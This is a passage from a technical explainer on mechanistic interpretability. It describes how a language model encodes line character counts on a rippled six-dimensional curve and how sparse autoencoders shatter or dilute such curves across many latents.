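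Two interventions show that the model uses this six-dimensional subspace. Removing it from an early layer hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break, while removing a random subspace of the same size did not. The other intervention used a prompt whose last line had reached 42 characters, with an implied limit of about 50. The next word, "aluminum", would not fit, and the model predicted a line break. The researchers subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line, and changing only the six-dimensional part was enough. This substitution also avoids a common problem with pushes, because the new position lies on the curve the model normally uses.

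### Why the curve bends

If the model represented character counts along a straight line, it would need some minimum distance between 41 and 42 to distinguish them despite noise, and 150 such steps would make the vector for 150 very long. Normalisation makes this worse because it discards length, which is all that distinguishes points along a ray from the origin. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would solve the problem but take 150 dimensions.

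A circle keeps all vectors at the same length, but it is short. We can get a longer curve at the same length of vector by combining several circles. For simplicity, suppose the 150 counts form a closed loop, and let the angle t rise from 0 to 360 degrees along it. The six-dimensional curve

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, cos 3t, sin 3t)/√3

goes around one circle once, another twice and a third three times. Every point on it has length one, and the cosine between two points whose angles differ by s is (cos s + cos 2s + cos 3s)/3.

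| Difference in characters | Distance on a circle | Distance on the six-dimensional curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| 50 | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| 75 | 2.00 | 1.63 |

Counts that differ by five characters are more than twice as far apart on the six-dimensional curve, so the same amount of noise causes fewer errors. But for larger differences, the distance does not always increase with the difference in count. Two counts that differ by 50 characters are closer together than two that differ by 25. Since all counts more than about 20 characters apart are at least 1.4 from each other, a short distance still means that two counts are similar, but a long one shows only that they are not.

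The real curve has such ripples too. Gurnee and colleagues found that the cosine between two counts is high for near counts, becomes negative as the difference grows and then rises above zero again. They reproduced the pattern by starting with 150 vectors in 150 dimensions, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest, and keeping only the five directions that best preserve these similarities. It also appeared in a simulation in which 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attracted their close neighbours and repelled the others. Gurnee and colleagues call rippled curves optimal, which is right for these simple models. It is less certain that training solves the same problem, but the similar patterns make it plausible.

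The extra dimensions also help the model to calculate. In the example curve, adding five characters to every count rotates each of the three circles by a fixed angle, which a single matrix can do. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads (the parts of a layer that compare positions) that similarly rotate the character count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. Before this step, the cosine between matching points on the two curves is at most about 0.25, and afterwards it is close to 1. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the line is nearly full. If both quantities lay on straight lines, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing instead of peaking where they match.

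### How SAEs cut curves into pieces

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the curve through individual features, found with a relative of the SAE that covers several layers. Ten of its 10 million features respond to the character count, each in its own range. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges get wider as the count rises. Two or three features are active at a time, and together the ten reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks at the feature directions.

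A circle shows why a sparse code cuts a curve into more pieces than the geometry requires. The strengths in an SAE cannot be negative, so two latents cover only the wedge between their directions. Four latents at right angles are enough to rebuild every point on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, but a point halfway between two of them needs a strength of 0.71 from each, 1.41 in total. With twelve evenly spaced latents, that total falls to 1.04. If the SAE may use only one latent at a time for the circle, the largest squared error falls from 0.5 with four latents to 0.07 with twelve. Training that penalises total strength and training that limits the number of active latents therefore both favour adding latents along the curve, as long as the SAE has latents to spare.

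Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a curve. In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents reconstructs the whole curve, using no more latents than the number of dimensions the curve bends through. In shattering, separate latents represent separate stretches of the curve. In dilution, many latents with partly overlapping ranges represent it, and no small group is enough. They prove that an ideal decoder would achieve compact capture if the SAE contained a suitable group and no two of its decoder vectors were too similar. For a shape in a plane, the cosines between decoder vectors must stay below 1/3. An SAE with twelve latents around a circle breaks this condition, because neighbouring latents have a cosine of 0.87.

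They tested this on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. SAEs with 512 latents came closest to compact capture when about four latents were active at a time. With fewer active latents the shapes shattered, and with more they became diluted.

They then trained five kinds of SAE on activations from a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with 64 to 256 active latents, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each of several known curves, such as temperatures, colours, days and years, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that improved the reconstruction most. The reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of dimensions the curve needed, so they classify the result as dilution, meaning that the code as a whole captures the curve but no small group of latents does.

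Goodfire, where much of the team works, describes two latents on the temperature curve in its summary, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* One is labeled "Cold weather and its effects", and the other responds to extreme heat. Both labels are correct, but neither makes clear that the latents belong to one scale. Automatic labels for position latents also often miss the latents' role in counting, according to T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which looked for the character-count curve in openly available models.

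Cutting a curve into pieces also changes which inputs look similar. To represent years, most of the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained learned some latents for the last digit, each active every ten years, and others for the decade. The codes for 1985 and 1995 can therefore share a digit latent, while the codes for the consecutive years 1989 and 1990 may share neither kind of latent.

To recover a curve, researchers have to find out which latents belong to it. Engels and colleagues used the cosines between decoder vectors, which works when latents sit close together along a curve. Latents on opposite sides of a circle have a cosine near −1, and the method can only connect them through the latents in between. Bhalla and colleagues instead use the pattern of which latents are active together. They fit a model from physics, the Ising model, in which the probability of a pattern is proportional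 to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where sᵢ is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not. The numbers hᵢ account for how often each latent fires, and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly two latents promote or exclude each other beyond that. Latents for different parts of one curve should have strongly negative values, because a text rarely mentions two temperatures at the same point. Latents that jointly span a curve should have positive ones.

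In a test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, this measure and a simpler one based on shared activity separated the three groups well, while decoder cosines did not. Nine latents are a small sample, and the researchers had chosen them for their role in known curves. When applied to a whole SAE, the method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues still call it a workaround, because many latents respond to several things at once, which makes the groups less distinct. They argue that researchers need new tools that look for curves directly. Goodfire is developing such tools, so it has an interest in this conclusion. However, the measurements on Llama support the narrower claim that current SAEs spread a curve across many latents.

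Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that curves could explain why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents, since a curve can be cut into pieces in many equally good ways. This explanation fits the experiment in which Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 artificial features in a plane. Researchers could test it on a real model by checking whether latents that don't reappear with a new seed lie along known curves more often than those that do.
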